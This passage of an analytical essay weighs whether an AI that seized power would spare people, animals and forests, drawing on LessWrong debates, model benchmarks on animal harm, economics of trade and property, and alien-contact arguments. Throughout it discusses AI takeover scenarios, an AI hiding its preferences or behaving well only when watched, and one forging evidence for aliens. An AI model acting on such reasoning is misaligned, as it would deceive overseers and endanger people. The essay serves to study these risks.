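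Yudkowsky answers that a drive can later be satisfied by things that had no part in producing it. Evolution gave people an appetite for calories and sex, which they now satisfy by eating ice cream and having sex with contraception. An AI that learned to please people might later find something that satisfied the same drive without involving people. Christiano thinks this argument would wrongly rule out human kindness too, since that also outlived the conditions that produced it. He accepts that an AI would eventually lose its kindness if developers kept training it on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap after it had become clever. He thinks such arguments might lower the chance of slight kindness to 50% or somewhat less, but not to zero.

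I think Christiano is right that nobody has grounds for near certainty on this question. But even if an AI shared a small part of human values, that wouldn't guarantee much, because how kind people are depends a great deal on whom they count as one of their own. When the debate resumed on LessWrong in 2024, one participant pointed out that humanity produced both Gandhi and Hitler, and that millions of fairly ordinary people followed each of them.

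### Caring in the right way

Soares accepts that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way, but he doubts that it would satisfy them in that way. For example, an AI might grant everyone's wishes, and only the most careful people would word theirs in a way that left them alive and well. It's also unclear what satisfying a baby's preferences would involve, or whether it would include letting the baby grow up.

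Soares gives a second reason, using fish as an example. He might pay $5 to give every fish what it wants, but not if he could spend the same $5 on helping the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. An AI that cared slightly about people could likewise find a use for a trillionth of its resources that was close to helping them but that it liked better. Sparing people would take few resources, but the alternative would take just as few, so the AI could still prefer it. This is why Soares thinks getting an AI to care a little is nearly as hard as giving it exactly the values its makers intend.

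Christiano replied that ordinary people don't behave like this. People who were helping some creatures would try something else if the creatures plainly hated it. He added that an AI wouldn't need a theory of what people would want after ideal reflection to avoid killing everyone, since it could just ask them. Soares found this partly convincing. By the end of the exchange, he thought a random AI was more likely than he had previously believed to keep people around and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them, though that outcome gives little reassurance about human welfare.

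The messy-preferences argument also applies to harmful preferences. One reader asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth of cruelty, or enjoy having power over others. Christiano agrees that an AI could easily have preferences about people that conflict with what those people want, but he disputes that it would be indifferent to them.

*1/trillion kindness seems to directly imply a small utopia* concludes that even this much kindness would give existing people long and happy lives. One contributor makes a related objection that other preferences could outweigh the kindness, so the odds that an AI is slightly kind may be quite different from the odds that most people survive.

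In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that after a takeover there is an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, and perhaps a 30% chance that it would spend more than a thousandth of its resources on this. Both figures include motives from bargains with other agents. He thinks the sort of kindness Christiano describes is "pretty natural, though obviously not guaranteed".

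### Would the caring last?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, expects the concept of kindness to break down as an AI comes to understand the world better. By analogy, someone from an ancient society might be shocked that people today do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make crops grow, but modern people stopped thinking in those terms without ever deciding to be cruel to the gods. Habryka thinks "existing", "agent" and "preference" might look equally confused to a superintelligence, which could then be kind by its own standards without doing anything for the people who are alive.

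The analogy with people who stopped serving the gods is weaker than it looks, because they stopped after concluding that the gods didn't exist, and no amount of reflection would lead an AI to conclude that people don't exist. Christiano also doubts that humans would give up 99% of their kindness to existing creatures if they reflected for long enough. Another participant argued that an AI with any kindness would avoid self-improvement that would make it do horrifying things. Habryka replied that the result might horrify people without horrifying the AI.

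Competition is a more ordinary threat to an AI's concern for people or nature. In the 2024 discussion, one participant imagined AI systems designing their own successors for many generations. The systems best at seizing resources would spread, and a tiny concern for people could disappear unless the AIs learned early to make binding agreements. Greenblatt answered that a patient AI could compete as hard as any rival now and act on its other values later. An AI that did this would keep its concern for forests, but the forests could be gone before it was free to protect them.

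### Leaving people alone instead of helping them

Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong contributor, thinks it is a mistake to describe kindness in terms of preferences, because an agent that sets out to satisfy someone's preferences will keep looking for ways to intervene. He suggests starting from strict non-intervention instead. The AI would treat people and their surroundings as a closed system, give it enough resources to keep running, and leave it alone. It could then work out which outside influences would not corrupt the people inside.

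An AI that respected a boundary around the Earth would avoid several of Soares's worries. It wouldn't need to know what a baby or a fish wants. It would also protect forests, which have no preferences to satisfy, as long as it drew the boundary around the whole biosphere, not just human bodies. To keep the biosphere running, the AI would have to let in sunlight and keep out its own waste heat.

But non-intervention would leave people as they were without improving their welfare, and it wouldn't stop them from clearing the forests themselves. It also isn't obvious why training would give an AI this value. An AI could learn from people to respect the boundaries of other people, but people have rarely extended the same respect to other species.

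### Pandas, frogs and screwworms

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the comparison between humans conserving nature and an AI preserving people, though conservation looks like the most direct evidence that a powerful species can value a weaker one. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they object mainly that the urge to preserve nature is another human peculiarity, which they don't expect an AI to share. They also argue that people would be in trouble even if an AI did share it.

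Human conservation is selective. People campaign for pandas, while the giant earwig and Australia's gastric-brooding frog, which raised its young in its stomach, died out with little notice. Many people would gladly get rid of the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The United States spent decades eradicating screwworm flies, whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals, from its territory. It did so mainly to protect cattle, and few people objected.

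Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people with much better technology might engineer parasites such as screwworms to numb their hosts, or to lay their eggs in plants. By analogy, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might find some human states of mind as repulsive as people find screwworms, and produce a new breed of humans without loneliness or without music.

People might fare better than the frog, because an AI that had learned from human writing would know far more about people than about anything else, and conservationists tend to protect the species that the public knows and likes. But well-known species also attract more interference. For example, people have bred dogs for their looks until some can barely breathe.

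A deeper problem with the analogy is that conservationists protect species and habitats more than individuals. They shoot deer to protect woodland and poison rats to save seabirds. An AI that cared about humanity in this way would prevent extinction and might keep a healthy breeding population, but it could cull the rest. The kindness Christiano describes is different because it concerns what each creature wants. Conservation is still a fairly good model for how an AI might treat forests, because forests have no wishes to override.

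### The hard case of livestock

Most people say that animal suffering matters, and many love particular animals, yet people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year. Most are chickens, which usually live for about six weeks, many of them in crowded sheds. The world spends roughly a trillion dollars a year on meat. That is about a hundredth of its output, a share ten thousand times as large as the millionth in Christiano's estimate. One participant in the 2024 discussion concluded that a small term in an AI's goals for being nice to humans isn't enough. Somebody also has to show that the rest of its goals won't outweigh that term.

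Christiano answers that people kill cows because it gets them something they want, and that they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. There is some evidence for this. The European Union banned barren battery cages for hens from 2012, even though the cages made eggs cheaper. Most people who eat chicken every week would be appalled by someone who killed chickens for fun.

The comparison also depends on why people keep livestock. They want meat, milk and eggs, which until recently they could get only from animals. An AI would have no such use for human bodies. But if developers had trained it to seek human approval, it might want that from people, who alone can supply it. It could then have a motive to keep billions of people in whatever conditions produced the most approval for the least space.

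Livestock are the clearest example of the difference between a species' survival and its members' welfare. Chickens are the most numerous birds on Earth and are in no danger of extinction. One reader who replied to Christiano loathed factory farming and would have given up a large part of their resources to end it, but wouldn't have minded a future without chickens. An AI that felt the same way about people would try to spare them suffering but wouldn't mind if they died out.

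### How current models weigh lives

Researchers have begun to measure what AI systems value, mostly by giving language models choices. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), studied how models trade off different quantities of goods, including human lives. For each good X, they fitted a curve in which the value of having N units rises with the logarithm of N:

U(N) = a ln N + b

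Comparing two such curves shows how many units of one good a model treats as equal to a given amount of another.

Suppose a model gives N human lives a value of 2 ln N and N goats a value of ln N. It would value ten people as much as 100 goats, but 100 people as much as 10,000 goats, so the number of goats per person isn't fixed. Each additional life also counts for less, but this follows from the researchers' choice of a logarithmic curve, so it doesn't show that an AI would value each additional galaxy less.

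"Utility Engineering" found that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives in the United States significantly below lives in China, and those below lives in Pakistan. An American company is very unlikely to have intended this. The result supports Christiano's view that training leaves models with preferences nobody planned, and equally Soares's view that such preferences are unlikely to be the ones people would have chosen.

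The main question-and-answer test of concern for animals is ANIMA, formerly the Animal Harm Benchmark. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), it has 26 questions that cover 13 ethical dimensions. A model can score well on such tests by writing fluently about animal welfare, even if it has no concern for animals. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) tries to avoid this by pairing two answers with much the same vocabulary, one that favours animals and one that acknowledges their suffering but reaches a different conclusion.

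### What they do when nobody mentions animals

Models may not act on the values they state, so other researchers have tested what models do when they act for someone. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models book outings. For example, a customer might ask for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville without mentioning animals, and the options would include a bullfight, flamenco and a cathedral tour. Across 13 such scenarios, picking at random would have avoided harm to animals 65% of the time.

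None of the models beat that figure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did best with 64.7%, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 scored only 19%. Every model improved, by 17 to 77 percentage points, when the system prompt instead described a travel company that wanted its trips to be good for people, animals and places. The researchers deliberately made the harmful outing the closest match to each request, so a low score may reflect a tendency to give customers what they asked for as much as disregard for animals.

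The models were also selective, avoiding a swim with dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time and a camel ride in Morocco 2%. They tended to avoid the activities whose effects on animals had received the most public attention. With only 13 scenarios this is weak evidence, but it suggests that models have learned the human tendency to focus on the harms that other people are concerned about.

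*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models will use extra fuel to spare an animal. Nine models each ran two tractors harvesting corn in a simulated field. Whenever an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or use fuel to go around it, usually two units from a tank of 208. The tractors had plenty of fuel and never ran out. Rocks damaged the tractors, and every model avoided nearly all of them, so the models knew how to steer around obstacles.

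When the briefing listed "your morality" among the things the crew would be scored on, the models ran over between 0.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) and 98.8% (GPT-4o mini) of the animals. Terra was also the best harvester, so it gave up little by sparing them. In a comparison of briefings, five of the six models ran over fewer than 6% of the animals when the briefing mentioned morality, and all six ran over more than 84% when it didn't.

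Even then, the models flattened at least 99% of the hay bales. Some models may have spared a few animals without prompting, which could be a sign that they care slightly. But the models were refusing to give up about a hundredth of a tank that they didn't need. Although that is a far larger share of their resources than the billionth an AI might give up to spare the Earth, it is still small.

All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals. Brazilek and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were protecting the farmer's property more than the animals. If so, the biosphere would get less protection, since nobody owns most wild animals. Brazilek and colleagues also cite an earlier question-and-answer study by Jotautaitė and colleagues that found the reverse pattern, in which models tended to justify harm to farmed animals but refused to justify harm to other animals.

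### What companies say they want

Published principles for AI mostly concern people. *AI Needs Biospheric Ethics*, an anonymous 2025 submission to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, reports that some sets of principles also cover other sentient beings, but few cover the environment. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, includes the interests of non-human beings among the many things a model should weigh. According to Brazilek and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats risks to non-human welfare as systemic risks.

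These documents describe what a company or a regulator hopes for. The travel results suggest that such hopes have only a limited effect unless the instructions for a particular job repeat them.

### From small choices to great power

Nobody can test how an AI would behave if it controlled the Earth, and there are several reasons to distrust predictions based on today's models. The most obvious is that their behavior changes easily. When HarvestBench added four bullet points about how the tractor worked, Sonnet 5 ran over 18% of the animals instead of 3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran over 39% instead of 4%, even though the moral instruction remained. Irrelevant text of the same length had no such effect. An AI running an industrial expansion would have many operating instructions, and after a takeover it would write them itself.

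Results also differ between tests. Four models took both the travel test and the tractor test, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the four on the travel test and worst on the tractor test. Noticing a harm that nobody has pointed out is a different skill from giving something up to avoid an obvious one. If the two tests, one involving a bullfight and the other a boar, don't bring out the same values, neither is a safe guide to what a model would do with a continent.

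A model may also behave well because it suspects it is being watched. Brazilek and colleagues found no evidence of this in 3,120 transcripts of the travel test, and a model behaving well only because it was watched would presumably have scored better. But a system planning a takeover would have much stronger reasons to hide its preferences than a model acting as a travel agent.

A very powerful AI could also show concern that today's tests miss. A struggling farmer may shoot a wolf that a millionaire would pay to protect, and an AI with vast resources could similarly act on preferences that a model working to a deadline ignores. This helps only if the AI has those preferences, and models given the neutral briefing showed barely any. Current models may therefore care slightly, but the results better support the view that their concern for animals comes mostly from their instructions.

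### Building the values in

Developers could train an AI to value living things rather than hope that it will care about them slightly. *Alignment midtraining for animals* trains models to be compassionate towards animals, in a stage between learning from general text and final tuning. It also tests whether the resulting models are compassionate towards people and whether they seek power, which matters because a model could conceivably learn to value animals at people's expense.

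*AI Needs Biospheric Ethics* argues that AI should not harm the biosphere, because harming the biosphere harms humans and AI should not harm humans. The paper defines harm as a large reduction in the number of living beings that natural systems can support, or in the ways those systems could develop. Under this definition, the death of an individual animal isn't a harm in itself, because predation and decay are part of how ecosystems work.

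The two projects could conflict. An AI trained in compassion for animals might try to stop wolves from eating deer, which could endanger ecosystems. An AI that followed biospheric ethics would let the wolves hunt, and so would disregard a great deal of suffering.

The biospheric argument is also limited, because its first premise is true only while people depend on the biosphere. If an AI could feed everyone from factories and supply them with clean air, it could destroy most wild species without harming anyone's health. People who love wild places would still lose something, but that loss is a much weaker reason to protect nature than the need to breathe. The paper also suggests making the AI depend on living systems to function, so that it would have an incentive to protect them. That incentive would be instrumental and would last only until the AI found a way to do without them.

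The paper also argues, without relying on human needs, that the biosphere may have moral rights of its own. An AI that accepted this would value nature for its own sake. The paper raises the objection that such an AI might also decide to kill humans because they destroy the biosphere, but answers that humans are an integral part of the biosphere, so a ban on harming it also protects them.

This reply fails under the paper's own definition of harm. People and their livestock now weigh about seventeen times as much as all wild mammals, and they occupy much of the land where wild animals could live. If humanity disappeared, the Earth could probably support more wild species and perhaps more living things in total. An AI that followed the definition literally could count human extinction as an improvement, just as conservationists do when they clear rats from an island.

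An AI that valued nature could, however, restore it without killing anyone, by growing people's food indoors, moving industry off the planet and letting forests return to a third or more of the land. This would take only a tiny share of the resources of an AI powerful enough to take over, and the AI would have reason to do it if it cared even slightly about people. People's safety would then depend on that slight concern, as nature's might under an AI that valued something else.

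## Whether people and ecosystems would be useful to an AI

An indifferent AI that needed something from people or forests would keep them only until it found a more efficient way to get the same thing.

### Machines that need people

Today's AI systems would not outlive humanity by much. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes this point in reply to Yudkowsky's scenario of a conflict in which everybody on Earth falls over dead within the same second. These systems depend on electricity from power stations that people run, with spare parts that other people make. The processors that run most AI last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Each step belongs to a few companies in different countries, and engineers learn much of the skill through apprenticeship.

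A clever enough AI might work out how to do all this itself, but AI Impacts argues that it would be risking its future on skills it had never tested. Testing them first could expose it, because people would notice an AI making its own chips much more easily than one lying about its goals. It could persuade or enslave the engineers instead, but they are scattered around the world. The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals, since an AI without them might not mind dying. However, such an AI would also have less reason to seize everything.

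A commenter objects that AI Impacts never looks at the problem as an AI trying to solve it would, and so misses obvious ways to reduce the difficulty. One is to live on less. Suppose a sixth of the world's AI chips fail each year and nobody makes any more. The share still working after t years is

(5/6)ᵗ

which falls to 1% after about 25 years. An AI that could run on 1% of today's chips would have a quarter of a century to learn how to make them. Electricity is more urgent, because large grids would probably fail within days or weeks without operators. A site with its own solar panels and batteries could keep going for years if robots could repair it. Killing everyone tomorrow would still be reckless, but an AI wouldn't need to rebuild the whole economy before it could survive alone.

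An AI stops depending on people once machines can mine and refine materials, maintain power supplies, build chip factories and the equipment inside them, and make more machines that can do the same. AI Impacts points out that most people have good hands but can't make a chip, so robots with good hands wouldn't be enough. Companies have a commercial reason to automate each of these steps, so an AI might become independent without any secret plan. A robot economy that doubled every year or two would already have reached this point.

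Until then, an AI would need chip engineers, miners and the farmers who feed them far more than it needed other people. It would need farmland, but not most wild species. The protection that comes from being needed is also strongest while AI is too weak to take over anyway.

### Lovelock's cooling system

James Lovelock, the British scientist behind the Gaia theory, thought that machines would need the living world for longer. Gaia is his name for the system of living things and their surroundings that keeps the Earth habitable. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, adapted from his 2019 book *Novacene*, Lovelock (2020) predicts that AI will give rise to self-designing electronic beings thousands of times more intelligent than people. He calls them cyborgs, though they would contain no flesh. "Initially at least", he writes, they will need people and the whole organic world to keep the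 planet cool.

Lovelock gave the NZ Herald the example of a conifer that stays cooler than a nearby slate roof on a hot day because it evaporates water. Over much longer periods, living things also remove carbon dioxide from the air. In *Gaia's Fever*, another extract from the book, he points to chalk cliffs, which consist of the shells of tiny sea organisms that locked carbon away. He argues that if the average surface temperature passed 47°C, the Earth would begin an irreversible change towards conditions like those on Venus, which even silicon-based minds couldn't survive.

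Earth's average temperature is now about 15°C, and Lovelock himself thinks it very unlikely to get anywhere near 47°C in the imaginable future. Killing the biosphere wouldn't take it there quickly either. Turning all the carbon in the world's plants into carbon dioxide would produce 1.65 trillion tonnes of the gas, enough to warm the planet by roughly 0.7°C. Soils hold several times as much carbon and might add about another 3°C. Living things also help draw down carbon dioxide as rocks weather, but this process works over hundreds of thousands of years. The Sun brightens by only about 1% every hundred million years, so a machine civilisation would have plenty of time to find another way to stay cool.

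An AI could start by blocking some sunlight. To cancel the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, it would need to block about 1.5% of the light. A shade between the Earth and the Sun would need an area of a little over two million square kilometres to do this, somewhat more than Mexico. Building one is far beyond present industry but would be trivial for an AI that could build even a small part of a Dyson swarm. Reflective particles in the upper atmosphere would be easier. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or so. Even Lovelock's cyborgs would probably use such methods alongside living things, according to The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*.

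Machines off the Earth wouldn't need its climate, because they can radiate their heat into space. Machines that stayed might work better in conditions that don't suit forests, since computers are easier to cool in cold air and oxygen corrodes metal. An AI that could set the planet's temperature might choose one too cold for almost anything to grow.

Lovelock's argument also gives little reason to keep people, since they don't cool the planet. An AI that wanted living things only for cooling could keep only algae and trees. In the Science Focus interview *James Lovelock*, he says that humans contribute more through their intelligence than through their metabolism. He expects that cyborg scientists might exhibit live humans, much as Londoners look at plants in Kew Gardens.

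### Would a curious AI keep people?

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has argued since 2023 that an AI built to understand the universe would spare humanity because a world with people is more interesting than one without. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from the online supplement to their book, that an AI could learn what is useful without feeling curious. They add that if it did want interesting things, it could probably find a more interesting use for the matter and energy that people need.

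A speculative essay, *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, argues that even an AI without curiosity would have reason to preserve human civilisation. It describes learning as compressing the world into patterns, and argues that better patterns help with almost any goal. It claims that a simulation can't supply new patterns, because it only works out the consequences of what the AI already knows, and that human civilisation is the richest known source of real complexity, since stars and gas planets are simple. For example, an AI that wanted only paperclips might one day meet a rival that wanted only screwdrivers, and something it had learned from people could decide the contest. The essay concludes that, once the AI was safe from people, it would leave for space and watch the Earth without interfering, since interference would contaminate the data.

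The claim about simulation is too strong, because working out the consequences of what you already know can teach you a great deal. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, started with only the rules of chess and became stronger than any human by playing against itself. But some consequences take so much computation to work out that it is easier to observe them in the world. Living things are a good example, since evolution has been testing molecules and bodies for nearly four billion years. Legal Planet suggests that an AI could use the results in chemical engineering, and that studying how species interact might help it improve its own design.

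An AI might not need a living forest to keep those results, though. Scientists have named about two million species of animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. If an average genome has a billion letters, and each letter takes two bits to store, one genome from every species comes to

2 × 10⁶ × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 4 × 10¹⁵ bits

or about 500 terabytes. That would fit on a few dozen ordinary hard drives. The library would leave out unnamed species, most differences between individuals, and nearly everything about how the organisms live together. Frozen samples and detailed scans would fill some of these gaps. For human culture, an AI could copy the books and recordings and perhaps scan some brains. None of this takes much land or sunlight, and Yudkowsky and Soares consider it more likely than an AI keeping people alive and well for their historical interest.

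A living world keeps producing new information, unlike a freezer, but the AI would keep it only if that information were worth more than whatever else it could do with the land. A commenter on the complexity essay asks how likely it is that a free and happy society would be the best source of surprises. The AI might learn more from people it forced to be creative, or from a species it had designed. The essay's author replies that this would spoil the data, as when developers train a language model on another model's output. But scientists often interfere with things to learn about them. Biologists, for example, find fruit flies and mice fascinating, and they breed them in enormous numbers, give them diseases and dissect them.

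### Keeping a forest just in case

An AI that saw no present use for an ecosystem might still hesitate to destroy it, because it might find a use later. Tropical forest can take more than a century to recover its original mix of species on abandoned farmland, and an extinct species doesn't come back by itself. Economists use the term option value for the benefit of keeping a choice open when you expect to learn more and can't undo a mistake.

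Suppose an AI could gain 10 points by building a factory where a forest stands. There is a 5% chance that the forest contains something worth 100 points, and a year of study would settle the matter. If the AI has to choose now and for ever, it builds the factory, because 5% of 100 is only 5. But it can also study the forest first. If a year's delay costs 1 point of factory output, waiting is worth

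0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 9 = 13.55

points on average, so it waits. After the year it still clears the forest in nineteen cases out of twenty.

The AI would stop waiting if it put the chance of a discovery below about 1.1%. It would also build at once if the factory were so productive that a year's delay lost 5 points, because waiting would then be worth 9.75, slightly less than building immediately. And if samples could preserve 90% of the forest's possible value, the AI could take them, build immediately and expect 14.5 points, which is more than waiting would be worth even with the original loss from delay.

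An AI that learned to rebuild ecosystems from records would lose this reason almost completely, because it could restore a forest after clearing it. Until then, keeping one example of each ecosystem and a few thousand people might be enough insurance. An AI that needed the site of the second-last rainforest would have a reason to clear it, since it could still study the last one. Legal Planet asks why anyone would needlessly destroy a trove of data, which doesn't address this case.

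### Hot dogs and horses

People could also offer to work. Under David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, a standard result in economics, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| Country | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
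| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia instead makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, and Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, they can swap 30 of Freedonia's buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Each country then has everything it wanted, but Freedonia has worked only 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Trade helps because making a hot dog means giving up 2.25 buns in Freedonia but only 1.5 in Sylvania. Both countries gain at any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog.

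The example assumes that the Sylvanians exist and have somewhere to live. Suppose Freedonia is an economy of machines that could do 45 hours of work on the land where the Sylvanians now work. Trade saves Freedonia one hour, while taking the land would give it 45 hours of its own, more productive labour. Unless eviction is expensive or something else restrains it, Freedonia does better by getting rid of the Sylvanians. Yudkowsky's historical example is the arrival of Europeans in the Americas. Native Americans could have traded their labour, but it wasn't necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land.

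Farms take up about 6,000 square metres of land for each person alive. At 10 to 40 watts per square metre, solar farms on that area would produce 60 to 240 kilowatts. An advanced AI chip uses roughly one kilowatt, so the land that feeds a worker on the usual diet could power 60 to 240 chips. Growing all the worker's food under lamps would instead take as much electricity as 6 to 12 chips. The AI would also have to pay for the chips and the panels, and many people today are worth more to an employer than a dozen chips. But chips keep improving, while the amount of food a person needs stays about the same.

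American farmers replaced most of their horses with tractors, even though the horses could still pull a plough as well as ever. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960. At the peak, something like a quarter of American cropland had grown feed for them, and tractors let farmers use that land to grow food they could sell. The number of horses later recovered to roughly 7 million, mostly because people enjoy riding.

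*On Comparative Advantage and AGI* concludes that no law of economics guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or that the jobs will pay enough to live on. Comparative advantage is a principle for deciding who should do which task to produce as much as possible, not for dividing the gains. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* also acknowledges this limit, although it expects people to keep a useful role beside AI.

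*AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* is more optimistic. It argues that people can specialise because they aren't perfect substitutes for AI systems, and that they become more productive as capital accumulates. Unlike horses, people also own the wealth that automation creates. This is a good reply as long as they keep that ownership. The economics writer Noah Smith, an optimist about human work, concedes that the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford food, but he expects governments to prevent it. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, which quotes him, notes that the argument then depends on governments being willing and able to intervene rather than on comparative advantage.

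### Trading with ants

*We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that people would trade with ants if they could. Grace is responding to the common argument that AI wouldn't trade with people, just as people don't trade with ants. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, look for leaks in walls and chase other insects off crops. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3 if they accept sugar. She guesses that for $5 a day they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria, where a human cleaner might charge $35 an hour.

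People can't trade with ants because they can't tell an ant what to do or promise it anything. AI systems and people can talk to each other, so Grace thinks the comparison between people and ants fails on the most important point. Even a person with no useful skills could make one valuable deal by agreeing to move out of the way in exchange for not being killed. Similarly, householders would gladly put a plate of honey in the garden if all the ants agreed to leave the kitchen.

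She also concedes that ants can do things people can't, whereas people may eventually be unable to do anything that an AI couldn't do better. People could then be less useful to an AI than ants would be to people if ants could talk. An AI also gains less from people agreeing to move out of its way if they have nowhere else to go. An AI that wants one valley may offer its inhabitants something to leave, but if it wants all the valleys, it has to give up some land to make the same deal. A forest can't move or agree to anything, so trade protects it only if one of the parties wants it there.

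### Is trade cheaper than war?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, thinks Yudkowsky overlooks the best reason to expect compromise. Billionaires pay workers far more than $77, and most countries with tiny armies aren't invaded. The usual explanation in social science is that fighting destroys things both sides want, so even without generosity, a deal normally leaves both better off. AI systems will start out inside a working legal system and can sign contracts, and Barnett sees no reason why they couldn't simply get rich within that system.

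How good a deal people could get depends on how much harm they could do. Let p be the AI's chance of winning a war and c the share of all resources that the war would cost it. If it fights, it expects to end up with p − c. It will therefore accept a settlement that leaves people with anything up to

1 − p + c

of the total. With a 60% chance of winning and a cost of 10%, the AI would let people keep half. With a 99.9% chance and a cost of 0.1%, it would let them keep 0.2%.

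Whether 0.2% is enough to live on depends on what is being divided. At the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, eight billion people would need about 4% of the world's land, so 0.2% would support only a small fraction of them. But 0.2% of the combined mass of the solar system's planets is nearly the mass of the Earth. People would do much better if they could reach a settlement with the AI after it had expanded into space, although by then it might be so strong that it would lose almost nothing by fighting them.

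*AGI & War* adds that trade is more advantageous than war today partly because people are the most valuable resource. Most income goes to labour, so an invader who kills the population destroys most of what the country is worth. Once machines do the work, the value is in the land and the machines, and an attacker could take both without keeping anyone alive.

People and an AI may fail to reach a deal even when it would benefit both. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that two common causes of war would be especially likely between them. The first is that people find it hard to measure what an AI can do, so each side could misjudge who would win. The second is that neither side can easily commit to keeping a promise. An AI that keeps getting more powerful has less reason to honour an earlier treaty, and people who foresee this may attack while they still can.

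### Law and property

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about whether AI will share their values. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares the future to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they mainly need neighbours who respect their property, whether or not those neighbours share their tastes. In the passage that the Foresight Institute reproduced, he adds that robots should use the same law among themselves as with people. In a rich enough universe, even modest savings would then buy a comfortable life.

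Some writers want to draw AI systems into such an arrangement by giving them rights. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, proposes letting AI systems make contracts and own property, so that they have something to lose from conflict. Salib and Goldstein say this would not be a complete solution. As AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) explains, the proposal envisages AI systems that still want to hire people, for example to maintain data centres, so it may work less well as automation improves.

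Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* relies instead on AI systems' interest in their own property. The other American states could easily conquer Alaska and take everything its people own. They hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that nobody would feel that their property was safe afterwards. He gives the example of Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks seized factories and grain and the economy collapsed.

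The Russian peasants, though, were producing the grain, and had less reason to grow it once the state took it. People living on dividends from an AI economy would have no output of their own to withhold. Rulers have also seized one group's property without frightening other owners. Henry VIII took the land of England's monasteries in the 1530s and sold much of it to gentlemen who felt secure enough to buy.

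Barnett and Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, debated whether AI systems would dispossess people who produced nothing. Dai argues that all the AI systems would gain if they agreed to stop paying such people. Barnett answers that there would be AI systems at every level of ability, so the unproductive might include some AI systems as well as humans. He adds that an AI that helped to dispossess others could later be dispossessed itself. Dai replies that sufficiently advanced AI systems might foresee all the later changes that mattered and know that they were safe.

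In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could easily distinguish between robbing humans and robbing each other. Nobody calls a farmer a thief for taking eggs from his hens, or refuses to do business with him afterwards. AIs might be able to inspect each other's minds and confirm that a partner who robbed humans wouldn't rob them. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. We can predict that the humans there would take over without knowing how they would do it. If a single AI came to dominate, it would have no equals to reassure and so wouldn't need a law against theft.

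The hen example shows what Barnett would have to rule out, but it is a bit unfair to him because hens never owned property. People would start with nearly all of it, and the first AI systems would have to rely on human courts to keep what they earned. How long this protects people depends on whether their claims become too entangled with those of AI systems to be worth separating. People's shares in a company they own jointly with AI systems, for example, would be harder to single out than a house with a human family in it.

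Wild animals own nothing, so property rights protect them only if the owner of the land wants them there. A conservation trust that owned a marsh would be as safe as any other landowner. National parks are more exposed because most belong to governments, which could open them to mining by changing a statute. That change would not threaten any AI's own property.

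## Whether other powerful agents would give an AI a reason to spare life

People would have little to offer an AI that had already taken over. They would also have no way to punish it for breaking its word, as *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* from Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement points out. A stronger agent might be able to reward or punish it. An AI with no interest in people or forests could still spare them to keep the trust of aliens, to pass a test it might be taking, or to get something from an agent it would never meet.

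### Aliens it might meet

In *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future AI, Chakrabarti (2025) suggests that aliens might find out if an AI had exterminated its makers, and would then trust it less. They could already know about humanity from the radio signals people have been sending into space for decades.

Those signals have travelled only about a hundred light years. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, thinks the nearest civilisation spreading through space is probably at least 100 million light years away, since a closer one would already have conquered the Earth. Astronomers at that distance would now see the Earth as it was in the time of the dinosaurs. The AI would have tens of millions of years before it met this civilisation, enough time to forge its own records or breed a few contented humans as evidence that it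 had spared them.

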